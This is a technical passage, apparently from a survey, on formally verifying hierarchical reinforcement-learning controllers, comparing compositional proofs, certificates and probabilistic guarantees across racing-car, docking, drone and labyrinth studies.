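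The inferred entry region is very small. The car must be between 75 and 83 cm from the left wall of a track 150 cm wide, within the first 24 cm of the segment, and heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. Its speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the region slightly to allow for the verifier's errors, then cut it into 5 mm squares, which gave 1,000 proofs for each turn. The table shows their results, with totals calculated from the averages.

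| Segment | Proofs | Average number of branches | Average time per proof (hours) | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 7,080 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 12,220 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 11,410 |
| Straight, from entry | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

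The proofs for the four turns add up to about 36,500 hours, or more than four years. The team ran them in parallel on an 80-core machine. If each proof uses one core and all 80 cores stay busy, the proofs take about 19 days. These times are from 2021, on 1.2 GHz cores, so newer tools and hardware may well be faster.

Branching accounts for much of the verification time. When the set of possible car states is wide enough that a laser ray could hit either of two walls, the verifier has to follow both cases separately. The same happens when the planner could choose either of two networks. Some proofs for the sharp turns had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

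Computing bounds on the networks took only about 5 percent of the time spent verifying the turns. The rest went into other calculations, including the car's motion and the geometry of the laser rays. Smaller networks would therefore save little time directly, but a network that kept the sets narrow could save a lot by avoiding branches.

A second version of the experiment removes the laser to show how much computation it takes to verify the driving alone. The controller receives the car's exact position and heading relative to the segment, the planner always identifies the segment correctly, and the networks have 16 neurons per layer. Although the entry region is 30 cm wide instead of 8 cm, each turn needed only 24 proofs, which took between four and five minutes each on average. The whole verification took about four hours, and would have taken about eight if the left turns had not been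 covered by symmetry. Both versions divide the task in the same way, but the one with the laser took several thousand times as much computation, so a good division into subtasks does not make a proof tractable if the controller has to work out its situation from laser readings.

### Why the entry region is so narrow

Part of the reason is that a larger set would take more proofs to cover. The car's centre can be anywhere in a strip 120 cm wide without the car touching a wall. Covering this strip at the same resolution would take more than ten times as many proofs per turn, even before allowing for a wider range of headings. Wider sets also produce more branches.

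The length of the region is an example of how much computing time one extra uncertainty can add. The car travels 24 cm between the controller's actions, so the controller may notice a new segment up to 24 cm after entering it. Ivanov and colleagues also verified the turns without this delay. Each turn then needed 20 proofs of two to three hours, and all the turns together took about 208 hours. Allowing for the delay took about 175 times as much computing time.

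The hand-over condition also favours a narrow region, because every car that enters a segment in the shared region must leave it in a state that fits the same region. A wide region works only if the controllers reliably bring cars back from its edges, and the inference procedure searches for the smallest boxes anyway. Speed doesn't make the condition harder to meet, because in the model a car already at top speed stays at exactly that speed.

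The guarantee therefore covers tracks of any length and in any order, but it doesn't cover a car that starts from a standstill or half a metre from the left wall, even though such a car may drive well.

Straights need an additional argument because they can have any length above a minimum. If the car is at the edge of a fixed range of offsets and headings and points slightly outwards, it briefly leaves that range before the network steers it back. The team therefore looked for a smaller set that the car may leave but keeps returning to. They proved that the car reaches this set from the entry region, and that from there it always returns after some number of steps, making progress along the track and staying within the limits of the exit region in the meantime. The laser readings in a straight don't depend on how far along the car is, so a single proof of about two and a half minutes covers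 every return.

### What the proof demanded of training

The networks in this proof were trained with a reward designed partly to help the proof. The reward gives points for every safe step and for progress after the turn, and deducts points for a crash. It also penalises distance from the middle of the track before and after the turn. Ivanov and colleagues included this penalty so that cars would leave each segment in a state where the next proof could begin. The penalty is much weaker on the sharp turns, because they found it hard to train a controller to stay in the middle there. A fast driver would cut the corners, so driving in a way that suits the proof may make the car slower.

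They also had to repeat the procedure three or four times with different rewards before they could verify a controller. An attempt can fail because no suitable boxes exist, which simulation reveals quickly, or because the verifier cannot complete the proof. The final networks were therefore selected for provability. This weakens the result as evidence for hierarchy alone, since they adapted both the structure and the training to the proof. The experiment also had no flat controller for comparison, because none of the single networks trained on a whole track completed a safe lap.

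The contracts are also less separate than they appear, because safe passage through one segment is a property of the whole controller. The planner can mistake a sharp turn for a straight, so the proof for the sharp turn also has to cover the network that drives on straights. If engineers retrain one low-level network, they have to repeat the proof for every segment in which the planner might select it. The team also had to verify left and right turns separately, because each proof covers the planner, whose networks, unlike the steering networks, are not mirror images.

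The planner can make mistakes, but its design limits the damage. If it chooses the wrong segment, the network that detects exits should report one at the next step, which makes the planner choose again. The verifier follows the planner's actual outputs, including wrong ones, rather than assuming that this correction works. The resulting guarantee is stronger than one that assumes a perfect planner, but it requires more computation.

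### Chains of certificates

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoid unrolling time altogether. Their test case is a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another. Its state has two position coordinates and two velocities, and a network sets the thrust along each axis. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. In simulations, even the quickest controllers took about 50 steps on average to dock, which Mandal and colleagues considered too many for a verifier that needs a copy of the network for each step.

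Their certificate V combines a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. It comes with two thresholds, β and a larger value α, and a minimum decrease ε. It has three properties:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- Whenever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not reached the goal, V decreases by at least ε in the next step.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.

V starts at or below β and decreases until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so it never rises to α, and the spacecraft never becomes unsafe. Since V has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal in finitely many steps.

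Mandal and colleagues train the controller and the certificate together. Once both networks satisfy the properties on all the training points, the network verifier Marabou searches for a state that violates them. If it finds one, they add nearby points to the training data and repeat. To make this easier, they fix V's value by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network only has to learn its values elsewhere.

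This worked only for small starting regions. When the spacecraft could start up to 2 metres from the target along each axis, all five attempts succeeded. At 3 metres, two of five succeeded, and at 4 and 5 metres none did within 12 hours.

The remedy is a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate, built outwards from the target:

1. The innermost controller takes the spacecraft from a small starting region to the real goal.
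2. Each further controller has a starting region that contains the previous one. Its goal is to reach either the real goal or any state where the previous certificate is at most its threshold β and which the previous controller does not have to avoid.
3. Inner controllers may have to avoid more states than are really unsafe. This set can only shrink towards the outside, and it always includes the states that are really unsafe.
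4. Each new controller must either enlarge the starting region or reduce the set of states to avoid. The outermost one must match the original task in both.

The planner is a simple program that finds the smallest starting region containing the current state, runs the corresponding controller until it reaches its goal, and then switches to the next controller inwards. Each goal lies where the next controller is certified to succeed, so every switch works by construction.

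These contracts depend less on one another than the racing car's do. The planner receives the exact state and cannot select the wrong controller, so the proof for one stage involves only that stage's two networks and the previous certificate. A more precise definition of the intermediate goals would include the regions of all the earlier certificates, but each stage would then add another network to the next proof. Mandal and colleagues rejected that option because it would require too much computation.

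The table compares single certificates with chains. Each row has five attempts at the final stage, and the times include the earlier stages.

| Maximum starting distance along each axis | Stages | Successful attempts | Fastest (hours) | Average of successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | none within 12 | none within 12 |
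| 5 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 | 7.7 |

At 3 metres, the chain took longer than a single certificate but succeeded more reliably. At 11 metres, five stages covered more than 13 times the largest area that a single certificate covered. The times somewhat understate the work involved, because each stage builds on the fastest of five attempts at the previous stage, and the time spent on the other four is not counted. A chain of five also has five times as many neurons as a single pair of networks.

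Even so, this is better evidence for the view than the racing car, because the training method and the verifier are the same in both cases and only the structure differs. However, it comes from one task with four state variables, and people chose the intermediate regions. Mandal and colleagues leave a general method for choosing these regions to future work.

### Searching for a sequence that can be proved

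On the racetrack, the track determines the order of the subtasks, and in the docking task the nested regions do. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, deal with tasks where the planner has a choice. They start with a drone and a set of networks, each trained to fly it to a particular region. The user describes the task in temporal logic, for example "visit regions 1 and 2 in either order, and avoid two obstacles until then". The method accepts only tasks that a finite flight can complete, so it excludes requirements that have to hold forever.

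The planner is a search that calls a verifier at every step:

1. Translate the task into a graph. Each node is a stage of progress, and each edge states which region the drone must reach and which it must avoid.
2. Choose an edge from the current node and a network trained to reach the required region.
3. Compute the reachable sets step by step. The edge is proved if each set stays clear of the forbidden regions until one lies entirely inside the target.
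4. Use this last set as the starting set for the next edge.
5. If the proof fails, try another network or another edge, and go back to an earlier node if necessary.

If the search succeeds, it returns a sequence of networks, the number of steps each one runs, and a proof that the sequence completes the task from every state in the starting set.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the example with two regions, the search proved that the drone would reach region 2 in three steps and then region 1 in three more. Another task allowed the drone to finish in either of two regions, but one of the networks had learned from 100 examples instead of 16,000. The verifier could not prove that this network reaches its region, so the search switched to the other network and proved that it reaches its region in six steps. In the last task, the drone had to reach region 1 before region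 2, but the network for region 1 flew through region 2 on the way, so the search found no solution. A planner can avoid a network that fails verification if there is an alternative, but it can't fix the network.

Wang and colleagues don't need narrow entry regions fixed in advance, but each of their proofs starts from the set computed in the previous one, so the surplus carries over from one subtask to the next. The proofs are also not reusable. If two paths through the graph lead to the same node, the drone may arrive in different states, and the verifier has to treat them as separate cases. With the racing-car contracts, the surplus resets at every segment and each proof works for every track, but only if the car enters through a very small region.

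The search can also miss a solution that exists, both because of the errors in the reachable sets and because it accepts the first network that works on an edge, even if another would leave the drone in a better position for the next edge. A more thorough search would take more computation. The experiments are also simpler than the racing car's, because the drone's equations of motion are linear and its networks learned to imitate a conventional controller. The method does not restrict how the networks are trained.

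### Contracts between layers

These contracts all connect subtasks that run in sequence. In many robots, however, the levels of the hierarchy run at the same time, with one planning a path while another follows it. Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024) develop a theory for this case in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*. The main difficulty is that each level describes the same vehicle in different terms. The lowest level uses motor torques and continuous motion, the middle level uses a list of points at regular intervals, and the top level uses named areas on a map.

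A contract therefore has to include a translation between levels. Sampling a continuous path at regular intervals gives a single list of points, but many paths pass through or near the same points. Translating the list back gives the set of all paths that stay within a distance δ of the straight lines between the points.

In their example, a wheeled vehicle with five state variables has to return to its base again and again, collect something and recharge between visits, and never enter a danger zone. The three layers make the following promises:

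- The tracking layer keeps the vehicle within δ of the planned line. It assumes that the planned velocity never changes by more than a fixed amount between two points.
- The planning layer reaches the next area within 30 steps, and its path stays at least δ away from the outer boundary of the two areas involved. It assumes that the tracking layer keeps its promise and that the top layer requests only permitted moves.
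- The decision layer chooses an order of areas that fulfils the mission. It assumes that the vehicle can carry out every permitted move.

Mazo and colleagues prove that if every layer fulfils its contract, the combined system satisfies the overall specification, up to the tolerances the translations introduce. Engineers can then design each layer separately and replace one without changing the others, as long as the new layer fulfils the same contract.

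A smaller δ allows the planner more moves but is harder for the tracking layer to guarantee. If the tracking layer can guarantee nothing tighter than 20 cm, the planner has to leave a 20 cm margin along every boundary, which may rule out some narrow passages. In the example, the guaranteed δ shrinks when the planned points are closer together in time or when the planner is limited to smaller velocity changes between them.

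None of the layers in this example is a neural network, so the theory has not made a learned controller easier to verify. Applying it to HIRO's manager and worker would require a contract that specifies the missing tolerance δ and a limited set of goals. A verifier would then have to prove that the worker stays within δ for every goal in that set, and that the manager never issues a goal outside it. The first proof could require a lot of computation, because each number in the goal adds a dimension to the set of cases the verifier has to cover.

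## Probability guarantees for chains of subtasks

The racing-car contracts guarantee safe passage in every case. No controller can fulfil such a contract if random errors alone can make it fail, for example if one in ten of its actions misfires beside a pool of lava. A weaker contract can instead require that, from every state in the entry region, the controller safely reaches the exit region within a time limit with probability at least p. These contracts can also be chained, but each added contract lowers the guaranteed probability for the whole task.

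### A planner made of success probabilities

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) presents a planning method based on such contracts. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to controllers that observe only part of the state, and includes a full proof of the main theorem. Their example is a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava. The system has to get from the top left corner to the bottom left corner with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava ends the run. Each of the twelve subtasks is to cross one room.

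The designer gives every subtask an entry region, an exit region and a time limit, and reinforcement learning produces its controller. An exit region must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside every other subtask's entry region, so that the same subtasks can start next wherever in the exit region the controller stops.

This lets the planner use a very small Markov decision process, the high-level model. The model has a goal state, a failure state, and one state for each group of real states from which the same subtasks can start. When the planner chooses subtask c, it completes the subtask with probability p_c and enters the failure state with probability 1 − p_c.

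The theorem applies to any way of choosing subtasks in this model. If every controller succeeds with probability at least p_c from every state in its entry region, the real system completes the task at least as often as the model predicts.

The proof is by induction along a route. Suppose the system reaches the start of some subtask with probability at least P. The controller for that subtask succeeds with probability at least p from each entry state, so it succeeds with probability at least p whatever the distribution over entry states. The system therefore reaches the following subtask with probability at least P·p. If the planner doesn't always take the same route, the probabilities of the successful routes add up.

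The successes of different subtasks don't have to be independent, because the bound on each controller holds regardless of how the system reached the point where that controller takes over. A controller may remember earlier observations, but only those since it took over. The theorem also requires a mechanism that stops each controller when the system reaches that controller's exit region. Neary and colleagues assume this mechanism exists, whereas the racing car's planner has to infer when a segment ends.

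### Splitting a target among subtasks

For subtasks in series, the guaranteed probability of completing the whole chain is the product of the guarantees for each subtask. Ten subtasks at 0.95 each give 0.95^10, or about 0.60. To guarantee 0.95 for the whole chain, each subtask must reach 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.9949, which lowers the permitted failure rate per subtask from 5 percent to about half a percent.

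When there are several routes, the targets depend on the route, and the best route depends on what the controllers can achieve. Neary and colleagues therefore solve for both at once. The unknowns are the targets p_c and, for each high-level state s, the expected number of times x(s, c) that the planner runs subtask c there. The program minimises the sum of the targets under two main constraints. In every state other than the goal and the failure state, the number of subtasks started must equal the number of arrivals:

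Σ x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) · p_c′,

where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 elsewhere, and the last sum covers the subtasks that lead to s. The expected number of arrivals at the goal must be at least 0.95. Products of two unknowns make the program harder than a linear one, but in the labyrinth an optimisation package still finds the best solution.

On a single chain, the solution gives every subtask the same target. With several routes, subtasks off the chosen route get a target of zero, so they don't need to be trained.

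Some targets turn out to be impossible, which is why the method alternates between planning and training:

1. Solve for the targets.
2. Choose a subtask to train, for instance the one whose controller is furthest below its target.
3. Train it for a fixed number of steps, then estimate its success rate from test runs.
4. Use the estimate as a lower limit on that subtask's target, since the controller already achieves it.
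5. If the subtask has used up its training budget, use the estimate as an upper limit too.
6. Stop if some route now reaches 0.95 according to the estimates, or if no targets can satisfy the constraints. Otherwise, return to the first step.

### Results in the labyrinth

In the simplest version, the labyrinth is a grid with 1,600 states, and each action has a 10 percent chance of producing the effect of a different one. The method first chose the shortest route, which uses four subtasks and passes through the lava rooms. This route required a success rate of about 0.97 in the upper lava room, but the controller for that room reached only 0.88 after using its entire budget of 500,000 steps. The method then switched to a longer route of five subtasks that avoids the lava, with a target of 0.99 for each subtask, and the system's success rate passed 0.95. Throughout training, the predicted success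 rates closely matched the measured ones.

A full run took about 1.5 million training steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop. A flat controller trained with the same algorithm needed about 30 million steps. In a continuous version, where the system pushes a ball through the labyrinth, the hierarchy met the target after 450,000 steps, while a flat controller hadn't met it after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the flat controller doesn't get the entry and exit regions. The comparison also measures training effort, which can differ greatly between two controllers that are equally hard to verify.

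A third version gives the controllers only a colour image of their immediate surroundings, 140 by 140 pixels. The controller in the upper lava room reached 0.94, the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route, and the planner again switched. The planner needs only one number per controller, whereas a worst-case verifier would have to bound a convolutional network's response to every possible image. The effort needed to estimate that number doesn't depend on the size of the network.

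The subtask probabilities can also be reused. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. They trained three controllers for the first labyrinth and only one new controller for the second. Before the agent had taken any steps in the fourth, the planner found a route made up entirely of existing controllers and predicted that it would meet the target.

### How much testing a chain needs

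The theorem is exact, but its inputs in these experiments are estimates, each based on 300 runs. If a controller succeeds in 297 of 300 runs, a measured rate of 0.99, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is above about 0.974. Five controllers in sequence at that rate would give an overall success probability of about 0.88. The predictions for the labyrinth turned out well, but they do not statistically guarantee an overall success probability of 0.95.

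Guaranteeing the success rate of a chain of ten subtasks takes many more runs if the subtasks are tested separately than if the whole task is tested. For the whole task, 59 successful runs with no failures are enough, because a system with a true success rate below 0.95 would achieve this less than 5 percent of the time. If the subtasks are tested separately, each must be shown to have a success rate of at least 0.9949 for the chain to reach 0.95. A simple way to hold all ten conclusions with 95 percent confidence is to allow each a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is then at most the sum of the ten chances, or 5 percent. Each subtask then needs 1,033 runs without a failure. If the subtasks are equally long, this takes as much simulation as 1,033 runs of the whole task, instead of 59.

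Most of this extra work comes from proving a separate claim about each subtask. If only the product of the success rates matters, 59 runs of each subtask are enough, provided that all 590 succeed. If the true product were below 0.95, the chance of all 590 succeeding would be less than 0.95^59, which is under 5 percent. But this takes as much simulation as 59 runs of the whole task, so dividing the task saves no simulation. It also gives a weaker guarantee for each subtask, so a new task that runs one of the controllers five times would need new tests.

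Testing in parts therefore saves work in two situations. When engineers retrain one controller, they can repeat its 59 runs and keep the results for the other nine, although each further attempt gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck. When they expect to build many tasks from the same controllers, they can test each subtask with 1,033 runs, and any chain of up to ten of these subtasks then has a guarantee of 0.95 with no further tests. From the eighteenth task onwards, this takes less testing in total than testing every ten-part task as a whole.

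### When a controller receives different starting states

These savings all depend on testing each controller from states like those it will receive in the chain. If a controller has a success rate of 0.99 from starts spread evenly over its entry region, it will still always fail when the previous controller always stops in the 1 percent of the region where the second one fails. Running more tests with evenly spread starts would only make the estimate of this misleading average more precise.

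Such a mismatch can easily arise, as in the ball labyrinth. Each region there covers the states in which the ball is within half a metre of a set point and moving at up to half a metre per second. A controller stops as soon as the ball enters its exit region, so the next controller nearly always takes over with the ball near the edge of the circle. In training and testing, however, the starting states are spread evenly over the whole region.

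Let κ be the largest ratio, over all entry states, of a state's probability in use to its probability in testing. The failure rate in use is at most κ times the failure rate under test conditions, because it is an average over the entry states and no state has more than κ times the weight it had in testing. The table applies this bound to controllers with a true average success rate of 0.99 under test conditions.

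| Largest ratio κ | Guaranteed success of one subtask | Guaranteed success of ten in series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem of Neary and colleagues avoids the problem because it requires the success rate to hold from every entry state. Their experiments don't establish this, because they estimate each rate from starts drawn evenly across the entry region, which gives an average rather than the minimum the theorem needs. On a grid, engineers could test each entry state separately, but the ball has infinitely many, and Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their values there are only rough estimates of the lower bound. Their predictions were still good enough to plan with, so the controllers apparently worked from the states they received. A different planner or a retrained neighbouring controller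 could change those states.

### Small models of each room

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, analyse the shift in starting states directly. Their system also moves through rooms, but must avoid adversaries that can follow it between rooms. Each room has a separate low-level controller for each exit.

Their planner uses a separate success value for each combination of entrance and exit, which removes the part of the shift that depends on the previous room. In their example, a room has three entrances, each with a different safe exit, so a planner given only the current room cannot choose correctly.

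To obtain these values, they train a small, finite model of each room along with the controller. An encoder maps every real state to one of the model's states, called latent states, and the controller chooses its action based only on the latent state. Standard algorithms can then compute the controller's value in the model. This value is a discounted success probability, where success after i steps counts for γ^i. Multiplying the values of successive rooms gives the correct discount for the whole route, because γ^i · γ^j = γ^(i+j).

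The remaining question is how far the model is from the real room. Let L be the average difference between the model's predicted probabilities for the next latent state and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If f is the fraction of steps on which the simulation restarts, then 1/f is the average length of an episode, and

|real value − model value| ≤ L / (f · (1 − γ)).

Delgrange and colleagues estimate L by running the controller and recording the probability that the model assigned to each observed step. The estimate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. It gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, which holds up to a chosen error with a chosen confidence. For an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, about 15,000 steps are enough, regardless of the number of states.

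In the experiments, the estimated losses for the four directions were 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.78, with γ = 0.99. These losses are far too large for the bound to be informative. A milder version of the bound, which averages over the states the controller visits and leaves out the episode length, still allows a difference of about 48 for the best of the four controllers, although two values between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing an average difference of at most 0.1 would require a loss of about 0.001.

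The models may be better than these losses suggest, because some of the adversaries move at random, and randomness raises the estimated loss even for a perfect model. For example, a perfect model of a coin toss gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so its estimated loss is also 0.5. But the bound doesn't distinguish a random room from a bad model, so it still doesn't guarantee anything about the controller.

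The theorem about shifted starting states also requires the controller to visit, in training, every state that the system visits in a room under the planner. Its bound includes the error in a learned model of how the system enters each room, and multiplies the losses from training by a factor κ. If training and actual use have the same set of entry states, κ can be the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.01 and only 1,000 states, κ would be about 21,000. The theorem shows that guarantees for separate rooms can carry over to the whole building, but with a factor this large it can't certify a building of realistic size.

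The controllers were still useful. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm failed to learn the task in nine rooms, even with extra rewards for approaching the goal. Delgrange and colleagues trained four controllers, one for each direction, and reused them in every room and in larger buildings. The table shows the results, and the measured values are averages over repeated runs.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Measured success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
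|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

In Delgrange and colleagues' own results, the predicted value is within a factor of two of the observed value only in the first row. It is between about 20 and 45 times too high in the next three rows and more than 700 times too high in the last, although they describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones. For a safety argument, overestimating these values is worse than underestimating them.

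### Certificates for random systems

Proof can replace sampling if the equations of motion and the distribution of the random disturbances are known. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each low-level controller together with a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The certificate is a function V of the state with these properties:

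- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- V is never negative, and outside the target it stays above some fixed positive number.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after the next step is at most q·V, where q is less than 1.

This is the probabilistic counterpart of the certificates for the docking spacecraft. Here V may sometimes rise, as long as it falls on average. V starts at 1 or less, so if it reached λ in more than a fraction 1/λ of runs, its average would have to rise above 1. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most 1/λ. In the remaining runs the system must reach the target, since V can't keep shrinking on average while staying above a positive number.

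Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound by counting the steps V takes to climb from 1 to λ. If V can rise by at most d in one step, the climb takes at least N steps, where N is (λ − 1)/d rounded down. After N steps, the average of V is at most q^N, so the probability of success is at least 1 − q^N/λ. With λ = 10, q = 0.99 and d = 0.5, N is 18, and the guarantee rises from 0.90 to 0.917. With λ = 100 and the same q and d, it rises from 0.99 to about 0.9986. Small gains like these matter in a long chain because each subtask's failure probability lowers the guarantee for the whole chain.

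The certificate covers every state in the starting region, and the target region of one subtask is the starting region of the next. A shift in starting states therefore doesn't invalidate the certificate, and the probabilities can be multiplied. The planner works through a graph of subtasks from start to finish. For each edge, it searches for the highest probability that the training method can certify, and for each region it keeps the highest product of probabilities found so far. It skips edges whose starting region it can't reach with the required probability.

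Žikelić and colleagues tested the certificate method on a square with nine rooms, where random noise disturbs each step of movement. The state consists of only the horizontal and vertical position. The method failed to certify anything when they applied it to the whole task at once. After dividing the task, they certified nine subtasks, with probabilities between 57.7 and 75.1 percent. The best route to the goal has three subtasks, certified at 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent, which multiply to about 33 percent for the whole task. A 95 percent guarantee would have required about 98.3 percent for each of the three.

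The result supports the view that dividing a task makes proofs easier, since the three combined controllers have a proven success rate of at least 33 percent and the single policy has no proof. Part of the reason is that the single policy was worse. In simulation it occasionally hit a wall, while the combined controllers never did in the plotted runs. The plots also suggest that the combination's true success rate is well above 33 percent. Each certificate underestimates its controller's success rate, and multiplying them compounds the underestimates, similar to the growth of reachable sets.

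The search also found a route that a person might have missed. The simplest decomposition, according to Žikelić and colleagues, passes through the bottom right room, but the method couldn't certify all of its edges within the four-hour limit per subtask.

### Guarantees about reward

The methods so far guarantee the probability of completing a task. A guarantee can instead cover total reward, which hierarchical reinforcement learning algorithms usually aim to maximise. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) examine when a good plan in a simplified model leads to nearly the best possible reward in the real environment.

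One approach divides the real states into blocks, such as rooms, and plans in an abstract model whose states are the blocks. An action in this model is realizable if, from every state where the system can enter the block, some low-level controller reaches each neighbouring block with almost the predicted discounted probability and collects almost the predicted reward on the way. The same controller must work for all of these entry states. The parameters β and α limit the two shortfalls.

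An abstract action may not be realizable if the controller's discounted probability of crossing a block varies too much between entry states. In one published example, a controller needs 11 steps to cross a block from one entry state and 21 from another. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted probabilities are 0.57 and 0.34. If the abstract model predicts 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, the action is not realizable, because the controller falls short from the more distant entry state. The model can depend on the previous block, as in the work of Delgrange and colleagues, but this helps only if the two entry states belong to different entrances.

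If every abstract action is realizable, the real system earns almost as much as the model predicts. With γ and γ′ as the discount factors of the real environment and the abstract model, and n blocks, the shortfall is at most

α/(1 − γ)² + β·n/((1 − γ)²·(1 − γ′)).

If the model is also optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates what a controller can do, the resulting policy is nearly optimal. The value of the best plan in the model is then at least as high as that of the best real policy, so a policy that almost achieves the plan's value must be close to the best.

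The bound doesn't depend on the size of the real state space, so it applies to very large environments. But it is loose. Suppose both discount factors are 0.95, there are three blocks, the predicted rewards are exact, and β is 0.001, which corresponds to an error of two percentage points in the discounted probabilities. The bound then allows a loss of 24, which is more than the highest possible total reward of 20.

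Cipollone and colleagues also provide a learning algorithm that plans in the abstract model, trains a controller for each action the plan uses, and lowers the model's predicted reward if the trained controller can't achieve it. They prove that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with high probability, using polynomially many samples. Of the methods in this section, it is the closest to an ordinary hierarchical learning algorithm, but people still have to supply the division into blocks, and the algorithm can't correct that division.

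Training relaxes the requirement that a controller must work from every entry state, and instead uses an average over a distribution of entry states. The bound on the total reward still holds if the finished system produces this same distribution. That distribution depends on all the other controllers, so retraining one of them can invalidate the guarantees for its neighbours. The bound also concerns average reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash occasionally, unless the reward penalizes every crash heavily enough.

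## The view that training decides what can be verified

Two networks with the same structure and nearly the same test results can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them, because training gave them different weights. Developers could therefore train networks directly for provability, with or without a planner above them.

The toy car shows how this can work. Its controllers all have the form π(e) = −L·e and differ only in L. If training counts only the offset that remains after ten steps, the best value is L = 10, which returns the car to the centre line in a single step. But the crude verifier then doubles its computed half-width at every step, so a set that starts at 5 cm reaches the wall at the fourth step. Suppose that training instead adds a tenth of the verifier's half-width after ten steps to the cost, and so minimises

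5·(1 − 0.1L)^10 + 0.1 · 5·(1 + 0.1L)^10.

The first term is the real half-width and the second is the penalty. The minimum is at about L = 1.3. The car returns to the centre more slowly, but it still comes within 1.3 cm of the centre line in one second. The structure is the same, but the computed set doesn't reach the wall until step 21, so the verifier can now prove 20 steps safe instead of three.

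### Penalising unstable neurons

A simpler penalty targets individual neurons. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If a neuron's input has the same sign for every state in a set, the neuron is linear on that set and adds no error to the bounds. If the sign can vary, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to use a looser bound or treat the two cases separately. Twenty unstable neurons can produce about a million combinations of cases.

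Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, penalise this instability in image classifiers. For each training image, they search for a slightly altered image that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, then adjust the network to reduce the change. They tested a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier proved that the classification stays the same for 46.3 percent of the images, compared with 2.3 percent for the next best training method. Networks trained by either method correctly classified about 99 percent of unaltered images and about 96 percent of images altered by an attack, so testing alone would hardly distinguish them.

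These figures don't apply directly to controllers. Each proof covers a small region around one image and a single pass through the network, whereas a controller's output affects its next input. As the set of possible states grows over many steps, neurons that were stable at the start can become unstable. Even with images, the verifier proved nothing for this network when pixels could change by 0.3, although more than half of its neurons were still stable.

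### Lengthening the verified horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, apply the idea to the closed loop. They want a controller that earns a high reward and is provably safe for its first K steps from every state in a starting region. Their model of the vehicle's motion is a small ReLU network, so K steps of driving amount to one deep network in which the controller and the motion model alternate. A standard tool can bound this network's output, and the bounds are differentiable, so it is possible to calculate during training how a small change in each weight would move them.

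At the beginning of training, the bounds after 50 steps are usually too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues therefore lengthen the horizon one step at a time:

1. Start with a controller from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm, and divide the starting region into cells.
2. For k = 1, compute a box that contains every state reachable from each cell after k steps.
3. Find the cells whose boxes overlap the unsafe set. Train the controller to earn reward and reduce the overlap, until no overlap remains or the attempts run out.
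4. Store every cell whose box comes close to the unsafe set, together with the value of k.
5. Increase k by one and repeat, including the stored cells in all later training.

The stored cells are needed because a change that makes step 30 safe can make step 12 unsafe again.

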